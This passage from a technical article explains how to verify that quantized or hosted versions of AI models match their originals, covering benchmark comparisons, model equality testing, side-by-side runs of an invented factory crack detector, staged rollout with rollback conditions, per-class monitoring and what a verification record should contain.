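- OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images, shows whether images reach the model.
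- MMMU Pro tests how the service prepares varied images.
- AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, calls for very long answers that can expose cache faults and quantization damage.
- The tool test also checks that each call has the right format.
- SWE-Bench tests full programming tasks. Moonshot has not released this part.

A service can compare its results with Moonshot's own scores, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025. The full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each, so few customers will repeat it often. The comparison works only for Kimi models and relies on Moonshot's service being correct. Because the prompts are public, a dishonest service could recognize them and answer with a better model.

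*Model equality testing* works for any model that the customer can also run, or get from a trusted source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the service and from a reference copy. They then count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character:

distance = average matches within the reference + average matches within the service − 2 × average matches between them

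Suppose two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 24, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 18. The distance is 20 + 24 − 2 × 18 = 8. If both sources run the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To see how large it gets by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate it each time.

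In trials with known changes, such as rounding to 4 or 8 bits, the test's median detection rate was 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 services for Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per test. collectgarbage applied it to GLM 5.2 and found that both 4-bit services differed from Z.AI's. The 4-bit services for DeepSeek V4 Flash did not differ detectably from DeepSeek's.

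A flagged service isn't necessarily worse. The distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the programming accuracy gap, and it doesn't show what caused the difference. The test can also miss compressed models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that it detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time, which is how often it flags identical models by chance. The paper also reports large distances between copies of the same model running on different serving software. Customers can first try the test on a reference model and a copy they have compressed themselves. If it can't tell those apart, a pass is weak evidence that the service matches the reference model.

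Other versions use more information. One by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025), needs only one answer per prompt from the service, but about 100 answers and their probabilities from the reference. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often each service picks each tool, which is closer to what the invented shop's assistant does.

### Running both models side by side

The safest way to start a release is to run both models on every input and act only on the original model's answers. Suppose the manufacturer in our invented example plans to install the 8-bit detector on five lines that together make 50,000 parts a day. In one day the two models disagree on 150 parts, or 0.3%, and an inspector examines those 150.

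| | Cracked | Sound | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original flags the part | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Only the 8-bit model flags it | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Both flag it | 425 | 205 | 630 |
| Neither flags it | Unknown | Unknown | 49,220 |

As in the earlier count of changed answers, checking only the parts on which the models disagree gives the exact difference between them for that day. The 8-bit model found 10 fewer cracks and raised 20 more false alarms. The checks take 7.5 hours, and inspectors would anyway have checked the 70 parts that the original model flagged.

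Those 150 parts aren't enough to calculate either model's recall. Inspectors also check the parts in the third row as part of their normal work, and that row shows that the original model found 450 cracks and the 8-bit model found 440. The cracks that both models missed are among the 49,220 parts in the last row.

Suppose inspectors check 1,000 of those at random, which takes 50 hours, and find no cracks. The true rate of cracks could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or nearly 150 missed cracks. The original's recall could then be from 73% to 97%, and the 8-bit model's from 72% to 95%, but the gap between them stays between 1.6 and 2.2 points. Running the models side by side therefore gives a good deal of information about the 3-point tolerance and almost none about the 85% limit.

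To check the limit, the manufacturer can collect known cracked parts in the same way as for the earlier recall test, covering every type of crack that matters, and send them past the camera. It should still inspect a random sample of unflagged parts, because the known parts can't include a type of crack that nobody has seen yet.

One day's difference may also be due to chance. The standard error of the 10 lost cracks is about 6, so the true average loss could be 20 a day, or 4 points if about 500 parts a day are cracked. If ten days give 250 drops and 150 gains, the upper end of the 90% interval for the loss is 2.7 points, and the 8-bit model passes.

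An assistant that talks to customers is harder to run this way. After the first reply, the customer responds to what the original model wrote, so the compressed model's later answers don't show how its own conversation would have gone. The compressed model's tool calls also have to go to a copy of the database, or the shop could pay the same refund twice.

### A small share first, with conditions for going back

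In the next stage, the manufacturer uses the compressed model's answers for a small share of the work. It could put the 8-bit detector on one of the five lines for two weeks. It should save the photographs and run the original on them overnight, which means renting the larger computer a little longer. Before the stage begins, it should write down the conditions for going back to the original.

| What to watch | When the result arrives | Go back to the original if |
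|---|---|---|
| Photographs without an answer in half a second | At once | More than 10 in an hour |
| Disagreement with the original | Overnight | It exceeds 0.6%, twice the earlier rate |
| Known cracked parts found | Each week | The model finds 38 or fewer of 50 |
| Drops minus gains on cracked parts | Each week | The loss exceeds 3 points |
| Deliveries that the buyer sends back | After weeks | Cracks that only the 8-bit model missed caused the return |

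Going back has to be quick, so the original stays installed on the larger computer with its own decision threshold.

According to collectgarbage, an operator called Umans tried serving a 4-bit version of GLM 5.2 for four days in June 2026. Each copy took about 420 GB instead of 744 GB and answered quickly, but Umans withdrew it after users reported that the model's reasoning collapsed even before its input got very long.

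After rolling back, the developer needs to find what caused the loss of accuracy. *Low-Precision Hardware Architectures Meet Recommendation Model Inference at Scale* (2021) describes a routine for models that change often. Engineers first reproduce the loss on a small saved dataset, then rank the model's operations by their rounding error on the inputs where the model did badly. The photographs on which the two models disagreed would work well as this dataset.

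### Watching each class when labels come late

After full release, the manufacturer learns about false alarms within a day, because inspectors check every part that the model flags. It may not learn about missed cracks until the buyer returns the parts weeks later, so precision can stay high for a month while recall falls unnoticed.

A weekly test with known cracked parts shortens the delay. Suppose the manufacturer draws 50 at random from a larger store each week and raises an alarm if the model finds 38 or fewer. A model with 88% recall would cause a false alarm about once in 70 weeks. If recall fell to 70%, each weekly test would have an 86% chance of catching the fall. The test would often miss a smaller fall, such as to 84%, so the manufacturer should also add up the results over several months.

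Tracking the share of parts that the model flags requires no labels. If that share drops from 1.4% to 0.9%, either the parts have improved or the model is missing cracks, and the original model's answers on the saved photographs can help to tell which. Agreement between models can forecast overall accuracy on unlabelled data, but it doesn't replace checking cracked parts. If the factory sends doubtful parts to the original model, a rise in the share it sends is another early warning.

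All these figures should be calculated separately for each line, shift, supplier and type of crack, because a fault in one camera could halve recall on one line but lower the average over all five by only a tenth.

### Changes that call for new tests

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New compression recipe, new calibration data or a retrained original | All of them, starting with the quick check of the file |
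| New version of the runtime, driver or compiler | Replay the stored inputs, then repeat the per-class test if any answers change |
| New decision threshold | Recall and precision for each class, on data that did not help to choose the threshold |
| New device | Replay, per-class test, speed and memory |
| New camera, lamps or supplier | Per-class test of both models on the new data, and perhaps new calibration |

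A new runtime doesn't always change a model's answers. Shin's Jetson and Raspberry Pi ran different versions of the same software, and their answers still matched on all 1,000 photographs. Replaying the same inputs on the new runtime shows within minutes whether the answers have changed.

A provider can change a hosted service without telling its customers, so customers need to repeat a short test on a schedule. One host of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 46% on the tool test in July 2026, about 30 points below DeepSeek's own service. Moustafa also found that services ranked quite differently on another model, so a service that does well on one model may not do well on another.

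### What the verification record should state

The record should let someone else repeat the tests and see which uses they cover. For the invented detector, it might read as follows.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Build | Fingerprint of the 8-bit file, the original's revision, the recipe, the calibration photographs and any unrounded layers |
| Where it runs | Conveyor computer, chip that does the work, runtime version, image preparation and decision threshold |
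| Requirements | At least 85% recall, a loss of at most 3 points and at least 60% precision on cracked parts, with the date of the decision |
| Recall on the device | 722 of 820 cracked parts, or 88% (90% interval 86% to 90%) |
| Loss against the original | 250 drops and 150 gains among about 5,000 cracked parts in ten days, a loss of 2.0 points (at most 2.7) |
| Precision on the line | 4,400 of 7,100 flagged parts, or 62% (90% interval 61% to 63%) |
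| Speed and memory | Slowest answers after eight hours of work, and peak memory |
| Not tested | Parts from new suppliers, lamps weaker than the present night shift's |
| After release | Conditions for going back, who decides, and the changes that call for new tests |

The entry for untested conditions is easy to leave out, but it is the entry a new user of the model needs most. Counts are more useful than percentages alone, since a later reader can recalculate an interval from 722 of 820 but not from 88%. The record should also link each figure to the script and data that produced it, as Shin's list of claims does. The manufacturer should store the replay photographs and their saved activations with the record, because the next test of a new runtime or device starts from them.
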